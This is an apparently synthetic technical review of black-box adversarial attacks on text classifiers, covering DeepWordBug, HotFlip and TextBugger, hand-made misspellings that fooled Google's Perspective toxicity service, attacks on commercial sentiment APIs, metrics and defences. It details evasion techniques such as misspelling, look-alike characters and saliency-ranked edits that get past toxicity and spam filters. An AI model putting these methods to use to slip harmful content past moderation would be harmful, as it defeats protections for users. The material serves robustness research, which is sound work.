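# Black-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers, from DeepWordBug to medical records

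## How a text classifier can be attacked through its outputs alone

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, forums to flag abusive posts, and shops to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. An adversarial attack changes a text slightly, often by a few characters or words, so that the classifier assigns the wrong category although a human reader would still assign the right one. In a black-box attack, the attacker never sees the classifier's parameters or code and can, at most, send it texts and see its outputs.

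Spammers were misspelling words to get past filters well before neural networks took over text classification. DeepWordBug (2018) automated this against neural networks by finding the words that matter most to a prediction and misspelling them. Later attacks swapped in synonyms, learned from their own earlier attempts, or used only the predicted label. Researchers also applied these methods to medical records, where the attack alters diagnosis codes instead of words. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model and count each input the attacker sends to it as one query.

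### What goes in and what comes out

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical commercial product, ParallelDots' sentiment service. For each text, it returns confidence values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" that add up to 1, and the class with the highest value becomes the label. Many attacks depend on these values, because a drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 shows the attacker that an edit is working even though the label has not changed. Large language models can also serve as classifiers, but their output is free text. In an example from *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a model is given a list of six emotions to choose from and outputs "Happy", which is not on the list.

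Neural networks compute with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. A word-level model has a dictionary that gives each word its own vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. All words missing from the dictionary share one extra entry, the unknown token, and therefore one vector. If "great" is misspelled as "graet", the model receives the same vector as it would for a rare surname or a string of random letters, and it can't use what it learned about "great".

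Crude misspellings work because a random slip in an important word will nearly always produce a string outside the dictionary. There are about 11.9 million possible five-letter strings, while the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film reviews, has a vocabulary of about 16,000 words.

Character-level models read each letter as a separate unit, so they need no placeholder for unknown words. Word-piece models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, split unfamiliar words into fragments. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) found that both kinds cope worse with adversarial misspellings than word-level models do, even though they keep most of a misspelled word. Against a word-level model, the attacker can do little more than make words unrecognizable. Against a character-level or word-piece model, every added,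 dropped or swapped letter produces a distinct input, which gives the attacker many more options to try. In the paper's tests on film reviews, one well-chosen character edit per sentence cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. That is a worst case, since the search could try every permitted edit with no limit on queries.

The effect of the unknown token is easy to follow in a toy word-level classifier with invented numbers. The model adds up a weight for each word in a review: +1.5 for "great", +1.0 for "funny", −0.8 for "dull", and 0 for all other words and for the unknown token. The logistic function then turns the sum z into a probability that the review is positive:

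P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the review "great film, funny script, dull ending", the sum is 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.7, which gives a probability of 0.846. The model labels a review positive when the probability exceeds 0.5, so it labels this one positive. Misspelling "great" as "graet" lowers the sum to 0.2 and the probability to 0.550, which is just high enough to keep the positive label.

### What counts as an adversarial example

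The formal definition comes from work on images. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, the paper that introduced DeepWordBug, state it for a classifier F, an input x and an altered input x′:

x′ = x + Δx, with ‖Δx‖ₚ < ε and x′ ∈ X

F(x′) ≠ F(x) (untargeted), or F(x′) = t (targeted)

X is the set of possible inputs, ε is the limit on the size of the change, and t is a class the attacker picks in advance. If a news classifier has the classes World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, an untargeted attack on a sports story succeeds when the classifier assigns it any class but Sports, while a targeted attack with Business as t succeeds only when the classifier assigns it Business. With only two classes, as in the toy model, the two goals are the same, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in their survey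 *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

The size of the change is a norm:

‖Δx‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

In an image, each xᵢ is a pixel value. Setting p = 2 gives straight-line distance, and as p approaches infinity, the distance becomes the largest change to any single pixel. If either distance is small enough, a person cannot see the difference. This justifies an assumption missing from the formula, that x′ has the same correct label as x.

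This justification does not hold for text, because words are symbols and no word corresponds to "great" plus 0.01. An attacker can slightly change a word's vector and then look for the nearest real word, but that word may mean something quite different. Li and colleagues found that in some vector spaces "better" is a close neighbour of "worst".

Gao and colleagues used edit distance, the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. It measures how different two texts look but is a poor guide to meaning. Changing "dull ending" to "full ending" takes one edit and alters the meaning, while changing "great" to "superb" takes several and preserves the sense of the review. Li and colleagues replaced the norm with a similarity function S and required S(x, x′) ≥ ε, but the difficulty is then choosing S.

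*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to the open-source attack library TextAttack, points out that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are identical. It divides attacks into those that aim for a similar appearance and those that aim for a similar meaning. Human readers have to judge whether the altered texts keep their meaning.

An untargeted attack only has to change the classifier's label. If the classifier already mislabels the original text x, changing the label may correct the error. Many experimenters therefore attack only texts that the victim model initially classifies correctly.

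### Levels of access

The possible attacks depend on what the attacker can see of the victim model. The table shows the levels of access that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes. Papers on text often use other names for these levels.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Other names | On the toy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's parameters and gradients (how fast the output changes with each input) | Gradient-based | Reads the weights of "great" and "funny" directly |
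| Score-based | The probability of each class | Soft-label | Sees 0.846 fall to 0.550 after "graet" |
| Label-only | The predicted class | Decision-based, hard-label | Sees "positive" before and after |
| Transfer | A substitute model, open to full inspection | Surrogate-based | Finds a misspelling that fools the substitute, then tries it on the victim model |

White-box attacks are mainly used to test a system against the worst possible adversary. An outsider who uses a cloud service normally has black-box access, and can learn much more from scores than from labels alone. In the toy example, misspelling any one of the six words leaves the label positive, so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from six tests about which word to change. An attacker who sees scores can use the same tests to rank all six words by how much misspelling each one changes the score.

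Providers can also easily keep exact scores from attackers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that they can truncate the probabilities or add noise to them. Label-only attacks still work against this defence, but they may need tens of thousands of very similar queries, which providers can watch for.

Transfer attacks need relatively few queries to the victim model because the attacker develops them mostly on a substitute model. They rely on the fact that models with the same task tend to share weaknesses. In the *SEP-Attack* experiments, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow transfer attacks 10 queries per text and allow 100 for attacks that search by querying the victim model.

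Queries cost money and take time. For *Learning to Attack* (2020), Zang, Hou and colleagues paid a commercial sentiment service about $0.20 per 100 queries and waited about a second for each answer. They cite a score-based attack that averaged more than 2,000 queries per adversarial example. At those rates, each example would cost over $4 and take more than half an hour.

### The loop that most score-based attacks share

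Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 published attacks from four kinds of component. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation proposes changes, constraints rule some of them out, and a search method settles what to try next. Eight of the 16 use the same search method, a greedy pass through the words in order of importance. For an untargeted score-based attack it runs as follows:

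1. Query the victim model with the original text x and note P(y | x), the probability of the true class y.
2. For each position i, remove the word or replace it with the unknown token, and query again. The fall in the true class's probability is the word's saliency score, sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x without word i).
3. Go to the word with the highest score and generate its substitute set, the replacements that the attack may use there. Discard any that violate the constraints.
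4. Query the victim model with each remaining substitute and keep the one that gives the true class the lowest probability.
5. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise move to the next word, and give up on reaching a limit on changed words, similarity or queries.

In the toy review, "great" has a saliency score of 0.296 and "funny" has a score of 0.177. "Dull" scores −0.079 because the classifier rates the review as more positive without it, and the other three words score 0. The attack first misspells "great", which lowers the probability of a positive label to 0.550. It then misspells "funny", which lowers the probability to 0.310 and changes the label to negative. With one misspelling per word, the attack takes 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 queries.

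A greedy search is useful because it needs few queries. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines an attack's search space as all the texts that its transformations can produce and its constraints permit. For a text of 20 words with five permitted substitutes each, that is 6²⁰ texts, or nearly 4 quadrillion. The greedy loop needs at most 1 + 20 + 100 = 121 queries.

This method makes the ranking less accurate. The toy model adds its weights independently, so the order of the words stays correct, but in a neural network the importance of one word depends on the others. Liu and colleagues object that removing a word distorts the context, and that scores from the original text become unreliable as replacements accumulate.

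### How researchers measure an attack

Papers on these attacks often report four measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack flips within its limits. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the victim model still classifies correctly after the attack. The modification rate is the share of words that the attack changes. The query count is the number of queries the attack sends to the model, usually averaged per text.

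Papers use different denominators to calculate an attack's success rate. TextAttack reports a DeepWordBug run on 200 film reviews against an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in sequence. The model misclassified 43 reviews before any attack. Of the other 157, the attack changed the classification of 128 and failed on 29.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Flipped reviews ÷ reviews correct at the start | 128 / 157 = 81.5% |
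| Flipped reviews ÷ all reviews | 128 / 200 = 64.0% |
| All wrong labels after the attack ÷ all reviews | 171 / 200 = 85.5% |
| After-attack accuracy | 29 / 200 = 14.5% |

Liu and colleagues count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does the same, to separate the model's own errors from the effect of the attack. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts after-attack accuracy from original accuracy, which here gives 78.5 − 14.5 = 64.0 points, the same as dividing the number of flipped reviews by all 200. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples, which would give 85.5% if the 43 initial errors stayed in the set.

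An attack's success rate over all texts equals its success rate over correctly classified texts multiplied by the model's original accuracy, so the two rates differ more when the model is less accurate. The Microsoft service that Zang and colleagues attacked classified only 71.6% of the test sentences correctly. Even an attack that flipped every correct label would score only 71.6% under the *TextDecepter* definition, which counts all texts.

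The limits on an attack affect its success rate at least as much as the choice of denominator does. On average, the successful attacks in the DeepWordBug run changed 15.5% of the words, about three in a 19-word review, and took 32.7 queries. Zang and colleagues cap the modification rate at 25%. Under that cap, the toy attack could change only one of its six words and would fail against the same victim model.

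Query limits can have a still larger effect. Morris and colleagues list no query limit for their benchmark, in which TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, changed BERT's classification of every IMDB film review they tried. Liu and colleagues allowed 100 queries and measured a success rate of 7.1% for the same attack on the same collection. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, warns against comparing success rates from different papers for this kind of reason. The two experiments also used separately trained BERT models and different restrictions on the changes to the text, so the query limit may not account for the whole gap. It probably accounts for much of it, because TextFooler ranks the words in a review before replacing any, which takes one query per word. With a limit of 100, it runs out of queries on any longer review before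 trying a replacement.

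## 2016 to 2018: Gradient attacks on text and the misspellings of DeepWordBug

The first attacks on neural text classifiers were white-box attacks, which used the victim model's gradients to choose what to change. Attackers without access to the gradients could still try misspellings by hand, and in early 2017 researchers at the University of Washington did this to a Google service. DeepWordBug automated the process a year later. It ranked words by importance, as some gradient attacks did, but computed the ranking from the victim model's outputs alone.

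### Attacks that use gradients

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The model represented each word as a vector of 128 numbers. For a given word, the attack computes whether a small increase or decrease in each number would make the current label less likely. Changing the numbers this way usually doesn't produce the vector of a real word, so the attack searches the model's 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose vector differs from the original in the most similar direction. It swaps that word in and repeats the process with other words in the review until the label flips.

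The attack flipped the model's classification of all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The model had classified all of them correctly but only 78.21% of unseen reviews, so the result may not carry over to new text. The method has no rule to keep a sentence grammatical or preserve its meaning. In one example, it replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent".

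Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, chose their words more carefully. They defined a word's contribution as the fall in the true class's probability when the word is removed, with a bonus if the removal flips the label. This is close to the saliency score that later black-box attacks use. Because testing every word of a long review is slow, they estimated the contributions from the gradient instead. Their attack then works through the words from the highest contribution down:

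1. If the word is an adverb with a high contribution, delete it.
2. Otherwise, pick the most damaging candidate from a pool of synonyms, typos that are themselves real words, and genre keywords. These keywords are typical of the opposite class in reviews as a whole, but of the review's own class within the film's genre.
3. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate in front of it. In other cases, replace the word, and require genre keywords to match its part of speech.

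On IMDB film reviews, the attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%. Much of that drop came from genre keywords, words chosen to fit the film's genre that usually signal the opposite opinion. Without them, accuracy fell only to 57.31%. In one favourable review, "a real winner" became "a real whiner" and "vicious blood suckers" became "horrible blood suckers". Those changes could reasonably make a reader think less of the film.

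Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to choose individual letters. Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The estimated effect of changing character a to character b at one position is:

gain(a → b) = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Here x_a and x_b are the inputs for the two characters at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible change at once. Without gradients, an attacker would need a separate query for each change. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, finding the best single change would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 queries.

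HotFlip combines several changes by keeping the ten most promising altered texts at each step and extending them. On AG's News, a collection of articles in four categories, it needed to change an average of 4.18% of the characters to fool a character-level model. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from World to Sci/Tech. The changes affected human annotators much less, with median accuracy falling from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the altered ones.

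Swapping whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar vector to the original word and the same part of speech. Under those constraints, one or two swaps fooled a word-level sentiment model on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Misspellings gave an attacker far more options without changing what a reader would understand.

### Misspelling by hand

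Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine toxic phrases from the service's website and altered the offensive words until the scores dropped. Writing "idiot" as "idiiot" lowered one phrase's toxicity score from 84% to 20%, and writing "stupid" as "st.upid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%.

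Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34% and was fairly robust to random errors in toxic words, so the attackers had to search for misspellings that worked. A misspelling that worked in one phrase often worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them and reuse it with little further testing.

The researchers also found that the service scored some harmless phrases as toxic. Adding "not" before "an idiot" lowered a phrase's score only from 84% to 73%, even though it was no longer an insult. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) found that the service still had this weakness. In *All You Need is "Leet"*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) retried the original misspellings and got high toxicity scores, but new tricks, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, still got past the service. Retests will be impossible after December 31, 2026, which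 Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for researchers who had relied on the service for measurement.

### DeepWordBug's four scores

Gao and colleagues proposed four scores for ranking the words of a text. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the words, P(y | …) is the probability of the true class y, and u is the unknown token.

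Replace-1: R(i) = P(y | x₁ … xₙ) − P(y | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ u xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

Temporal Head: H(i) = P(y | x₁ … xᵢ) − P(y | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Temporal Tail: T(i) = P(y | xᵢ … xₙ) − P(y | xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

Combined: C(i) = H(i) + λT(i)

The greedy loop uses Replace-1 as its saliency score. The head score measures what a word adds to the words before it, and the tail score measures what it adds to the words after it. The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score.

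The toy review "great film, funny script, dull ending" gives the following scores, with λ set to 1. An empty text has a sum of 0, so its probability is 0.5. Each combined score is the sum of the unrounded head and tail scores.

| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.296 | 0.613 |
| funny | 0.177 | 0.107 | 0.240 | 0.346 |
| dull | −0.079 | −0.079 | −0.190 | −0.269 |
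| film, script, ending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four scores rank "great" first and "funny" second, but the tail score for "funny" is more than twice its head score. The logistic function flattens as the probability approaches 1, so a positive word adds less when other positive words are already there. In the head calculation, "great" has already raised the probability to 0.818 before "funny" is added. In the tail calculation, the only other words are "script, dull ending", so "funny" raises the probability more.

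This can change the ranking. If the reviewer had written "funny script, great film, dull ending", the toy model's probability would still be 0.846 and the Replace-1 scores would not change. The head scores would become 0.231 for "funny" and 0.193 for "great", which puts the wrong word first. An attacker allowed only one misspelling would lower the probability to 0.668 by following the head score, but to 0.550 by following Replace-1. The tail scores (0.358 for "great" and 0.177 for "funny") and the combined score keep the right order.

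### What the scores cost

The head score appears to have a computational advantage. A recurrent network such as an LSTM processes a text word by word and updates an internal state at each step. Applying the network's output layer to each state would give the probability for every prefix, and so all the head scores, in a single forward pass.

However, an attacker can do this only with access to the model's internal states or to an output at every step. An ordinary API returns one set of probabilities per text, so the attacker has to submit "great", "great film", "great film funny" and so on as separate queries. The shortcut doesn't fully work even for the word-level victim model in DeepWordBug's main experiments. That model was bidirectional, so a second LSTM read the text from the last word to the first. This backward LSTM would have to start again for each prefix, because each one ends at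 a different word.

For a text of n words, Replace-1 takes n + 1 queries, including one for the original text. The head and tail scores take n queries each, plus one for the empty text if the service accepts it. The combined score takes 2n − 1 plus the empty text, since the head and tail scores share the query for the full text. Without the empty text, the toy review needs 7 queries for Replace-1, 6 for the head or tail score and 11 for the combined score. For a 130-word review, about the average length in one of the paper's collections, the combined score needs about 260 queries and the others about 130. In black-box use, the head score therefore saves almost no queries over Replace-1. A later attack on medical records used the head score with hospital visits in place of words.

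OpenAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, sends each prefix and suffix as a separate query. It never queries the empty text, so the first word ("great" in the toy review) gets a head score of 0. Its head and tail options also differ from the published method in ways that should weaken them. Both start with the lowest-scoring words, and the tail option assigns each word's effect to the word after it. The default option, Replace-1, has neither problem. Experiments that use the library's head or tail options are therefore poor evidence about the scores as Gao and colleagues defined them.

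### Edits and the edit-distance limit

DeepWordBug has four ways to misspell a word. Apart from the choice of word, the edits are random.

| Edit | Example | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two adjacent letters | great → graet | 2 |
| Substitute a random letter | great → gteat | 1 |
| Delete a random letter | great → grat | 1 |
| Insert a random letter | great → grehat | 1 |

The choice of edit hardly matters against a word-level model, because nearly all misspellings become the same unknown token. Occasionally an edit produces another real word, as when one substitution turns "funny" into "sunny" or "bunny". The DeepWordBug experiments replaced characters with spaces against the character-level model, so that "could" became "co ld". TextBugger, later in 2018, chose among several possible edits by testing their effects.

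ε limits the total edit distance between the original and altered texts. The algorithm adds up the distance from each edit and stops when the total reaches ε. In the toy review, ε = 2 is enough to flip the label, with one substitution in "great" and one in "funny". Swapping letters in the same two words instead gives a total distance of 4.

Replace-1 predicts the effect of misspelling "great" exactly, because the misspelling maps to the same unknown token that the attacker used to compute the score. It underestimates the effect of then misspelling "funny", which lowers the probability by 0.240 rather than the predicted 0.177, because DeepWordBug doesn't recalculate its scores after each edit.

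The published algorithm also keeps editing after the label flips, until it reaches its limit. The version in TextAttack tries all four kinds of edit on each word, keeps the most damaging one and stops once the attack succeeds. It also skips common function words and never edits the same word twice. These changes use more queries to make fewer edits, so the library's success and modification rates don't apply to the original algorithm.

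### Results on eight collections

Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight text datasets: AG's News, two sets each of Amazon and Yelp reviews, DBPedia encyclopedia entries, Yahoo! Answers questions and Enron emails. They attacked two models, a bidirectional word-level LSTM (Word-LSTM) and a character-level convolutional network (Char-CNN). Two baselines used the same edits, but one applied them to random tokens and the other to the tokens with the largest gradients.

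The average falls in accuracy across the eight datasets at ε = 30 were as follows. Each figure is a percentage of the original accuracy, so a drop from 90% to 45% counts as 50%.

| How the attack chose its targets | Word-LSTM | Char-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
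| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The paper's headline figures, 68% for Word-LSTM and 48% for Char-CNN, come from different scores. An attacker who didn't know which type of model they were attacking would do best on average with Replace-1. The head score did no better than random choice against Char-CNN, perhaps because a convolutional network doesn't build its prediction word by word as an LSTM does. The combined score did not beat the best single score on either model.

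DeepWordBug's better results than the gradient baseline do not show that it is stronger than white-box attacks in general. The baseline used gradients only to choose where to make random edits, whereas HotFlip also used them to choose the new letter. The paper's figures for the baseline are also inconsistent. For AG's News on Word-LSTM, it reports an accuracy of 48.5% after the gradient attack but a fall of only 10.13%, although a drop from 90.5% to 48.5% is a relative fall of 46.4%. If the accuracy is right, the baseline's average fall rises from 16.5% to about 21%, still far below DeepWordBug's.

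An edit distance limit of 30 also allows large changes to short texts. With one substitution per word, an attack on Word-LSTM can misspell 30 words. That is 16% of an average Enron email of 190 words, the example the paper gives, but 74% of an average AG's News article of about 41 words. Yet random misspelling under the same limit lowered accuracy on AG's News only from 90.5% to 89.3%, which is surprisingly little if it changed three-quarters of the words. The random baseline may have made fewer changes than the limit allowed.

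Gao and colleagues argued that people can read through such errors, and cited a psychological study in which swapped letters slowed reading by about 11%. Some of their own examples are harder to read. One altered email includes "woulg yuo hvae" and "texma gsa ststem" (originally "texas gas system"). The same email mentions a "texoma curve", so a reader could easily confuse the two names.

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) presented a shorter version of the work at a workshop that May, titled *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Fool Deep Learning Classifiers*. It covered only two datasets. Accuracy fell from 99% to around 40% on Enron emails and from 87% to about 26% on IMDB reviews.

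In the Enron emails, misspellings worked better at getting ordinary emails labelled as spam than at getting spam through. This was because about 70% of the unknown tokens in that collection appeared in spam, so the model could learn to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam. Some spam did get through, including a refinancing offer with "news" and "thousands" misspelled.

### Transfer and defences

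To test transfer, Gao and colleagues trained four word-level LSTMs for the same tasks. The models differed in whether they processed text in one direction or both, and in whether they started with random word vectors or pretrained ones from GloVe. Texts altered to fool one model cut the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. This makes sense for word-level models, since a misspelling missing from one model's dictionary will probably be missing from another's. Because the four models were so similar, the test gives little indication of how well the attack would transfer to a character-level model.

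The researchers then tried several defences. Varying the dictionary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words made little difference. Rejecting uncertain predictions would not have helped much on Enron emails, because the model gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 for 90% of the adversarial examples.

Spelling correction helped more, but its success depended on the type of edit. On AG's News, the attack reduced one LSTM's accuracy from 88.45% to between 12% and 15%. A spelling corrector restored accuracy to 82.07% when the attack inserted one letter per word, but to only 33.67% when it deleted two.

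The researchers retrained a model on 20,000 adversarial examples and their originals. After ten passes through this data, accuracy on adversarial examples rose from around 12% to 62%, while accuracy on normal text fell slightly. Ebrahimi and colleagues had also found that such training gave only partial protection. Training on HotFlip's examples reduced that attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, while training on random character changes reduced it only to 95.63%.

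## 2018 to 2019: TextBugger and the test on commercial services

Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug only on models they had trained themselves. Li and colleagues, who presented TextBugger at a security conference in February 2019, also tested their attack on commercial products, including the sentiment services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Such services limit free use, so an attacker has good reason to use few queries. TextBugger first identifies the important sentences in a document and then the important words within them. It also tests several edits on each word and keeps the most damaging one, whereas DeepWordBug picks an edit at random.

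### From sentences to words to edits

Against a black-box victim model, the attack on a document with true class y runs as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences and send each one to the victim model on its own. Note the probability of y.
2. Discard every sentence that gets a label other than y. Sort the rest from the highest probability to the lowest.
3. Take the top sentence and delete its words one at a time to get their saliency scores.
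4. Take the highest-scoring word, make five altered versions of it, and query the victim model with each. Keep the version that gives y the lowest probability.
5. Compare the altered document with the original, and give up if their similarity is 0.8 or less.
6. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise move to the next word, and to the next sentence when the words run out.

Four of the five edits change characters, and the fifth replaces the whole word.

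| Edit | "foolish" becomes | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish | Only in words of fewer than six letters |
| Delete a letter | folish | Never the first or last letter |
| Swap two adjacent letters | fooilsh | Only in words of more than four letters, and never the first or last letter |
| Substitute a look-alike character or a neighbouring key | fo0lish | None |
| Replace the word with a near neighbour | silly | One of the five nearest words in a set of GloVe vectors |

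TextBugger's rule is to insert spaces only into short words, because a space can split a long word into two real words. The paper's own example, "foolish", breaks this rule because it has seven letters.

Near neighbours in the vector space are not always good substitutes. In one attack on Perspective, "hell" became "helled". In another, on a convolutional network, "no" became "No", and the capital letter alone affected the prediction. Li and colleagues suspect that the two forms had separate vectors.

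To measure similarity, the attack uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector. For vectors p and q, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

The encoder runs on the attacker's side, so this check needs no queries. But the published algorithm ends the attack if the most damaging edit takes the document below the threshold, even if a milder edit to the same word would have passed. It also keeps the best of the five edits even when none of them lowers the probability of y.

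The white-box version skips the sentence step and ranks every word by the gradient of the true class's probability. It then chooses among the same five edits in the same way.

### What the sentence filter saves, and when it fails

For a document of ten sentences with twenty words each, ranking every word by deletion takes 200 queries. TextBugger uses 10 queries to rank the sentences and 20 to rank the words of the top sentence. If edits to three words then flip the label, at five queries per word, they add 15 queries, for a total of 45. The same edits after a full ranking would bring the total to 215. Both totals exclude the one query for the original document.

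Li and colleagues describe the attack's complexity as sub-linear in the length of the text. The number of queries still grows linearly, because each extra sentence adds at least one, but it grows much more slowly than if the attack ranked every word. Going from ten sentences to twenty would raise the total from 45 queries to 55, while ranking every word would raise it from 200 to 400. The advantage disappears if the text is a single sentence, or if the attack has to work through every sentence before the label flips.

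The filter works only if at least one sentence, classified on its own, gets the same label as the whole document. Suppose the toy classifier starts every text's sum at −1.2, as it might after training on mostly negative reviews. "The script is funny" then has a sum of 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and a probability of 0.450, so the model labels it negative. "The cast is funny" gets the same result. Together the two sentences have a sum of 0.8 and a probability of 0.690, which makes the review positive. TextBugger would discard both sentences and have nothing left to attack, although misspelling either "funny" would flip the review's label.

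Ordinary writing can cause the same problem. In "Everyone told me this was a masterpiece. Everyone was wrong", the first sentence looks positive and the second doesn't mention films. A classifier may well label the two together negative, but it might not label either one negative on its own. The filter also rules out edits to sentences that already count against the review's label, where a stronger word might have been enough to change that label.

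### Tests on offline models

Li and colleagues used three datasets. The IMDB set has 50,000 film reviews averaging 216 words each, and the Rotten Tomatoes set has 10,662 review snippets averaging 32 words. For toxicity detection, they used 25,260 Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition, half of them toxic, averaging 55 words.

TextBugger trained a logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM on each collection and attacked them with the white-box version of its method. The attack flipped between 80.2% and 95.2% of labels and changed between 4.2% and 10.8% of the words. Editing a random 10% of the words flipped no more than 2.7% of labels. Two methods adapted from attacks on images, which shift the word vectors and then find the nearest real words, flipped between 23.9% and 41.1%.

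The paper's tables sometimes disagree. For the LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes, one table gives a success rate of 80.2% and another gives 88.2%. Differences of a few points between models are therefore unreliable, but the gap between TextBugger and the other methods is far too large to result from such errors.

### Tests on commercial services

TextBugger tested its black-box attack on ten sentiment classifiers, nine of them online services and the other a pretrained model that Facebook had released for its fastText software. The results on IMDB reviews were as follows.

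| Victim model | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | DeepWordBug time | TextBugger time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 44 s | 4.6 s |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 182 s | 23 s |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 57.3% | 97.2% | 303 s | 59 s |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 691 s | 99 s |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 94.3% | 889 s | 134 s |
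| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 79.6% | 92.0% | 813 s | 129 s |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 674 s | 45 s |
| Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 0.14 s | 0.03 s |
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 267 s | 33 s |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 586 s | 117 s |

The paper's best-known result is on Amazon Comprehend, where the attack flipped the label of every review, taking 4.61 seconds per review on average, with a similarity of 97%. Similarity here is the cosine between two vectors, not a judgment by human readers. The attack changed 1.2% of the words, or two or three in an average review, so it probably needed close to the 45 queries in the example above. At that count, each query would have taken about a tenth of a second.

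In one case, Amazon's service rated a review of a Jodie Foster film as 100% negative. The attack put a space in "weak" and look-alike characters in "terrible" and "Unfortunately", and the rating changed to 89% positive. A human reader would still have no doubt that the writer disliked the film.

Li and colleagues do not define their success rate, but it is almost certainly the share of correctly classified reviews the attack flipped. If it were the share of all reviews flipped, it could not have reached 100% against Amazon's service, which had classified only 75.3% correctly. If it were the share of all reviews misclassified after the attack, DeepWordBug could not have scored as low as 9.5% against TheySay, which had misclassified 14% before any attack.

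The number of reviews behind each rate is less clear. It must be far below the 25,000 in the IMDB test set, because DeepWordBug, at 813 seconds per review, would have needed 235 days to attack them all on ParallelDots one after another. Cost keeps samples small in such tests. *TextHacker* (2022), which presents a label-only attack, tested it on Amazon's sentiment service with only 20 IMDB reviews.

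The comparison with DeepWordBug is also not quite even, because Li and colleagues had DeepWordBug change a fixed 10% of the words, while TextBugger could change as many as the similarity threshold allowed. On IMDB this did not help TextBugger much, since the share of words it changed never averaged more than 8.9%. Most of its higher success rate probably comes from testing five edits and choosing among them.

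The sentence filter appears to have saved queries, judging by the running times. On IMDB, TextBugger was between 5 and 15 times as fast as DeepWordBug. On the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, which often have only one sentence, its speed advantage was smaller for eight of the ten victim models. Its success rates on the snippets ranged from 65.5% against fastText to 98.8% against IBM Watson.

Toxicity classifiers were more resistant to attack. Li and colleagues trained two of the five themselves, one with fastText and the other with IBM's Natural Language Classifier, a service that let customers build their own models.

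| Victim model | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |
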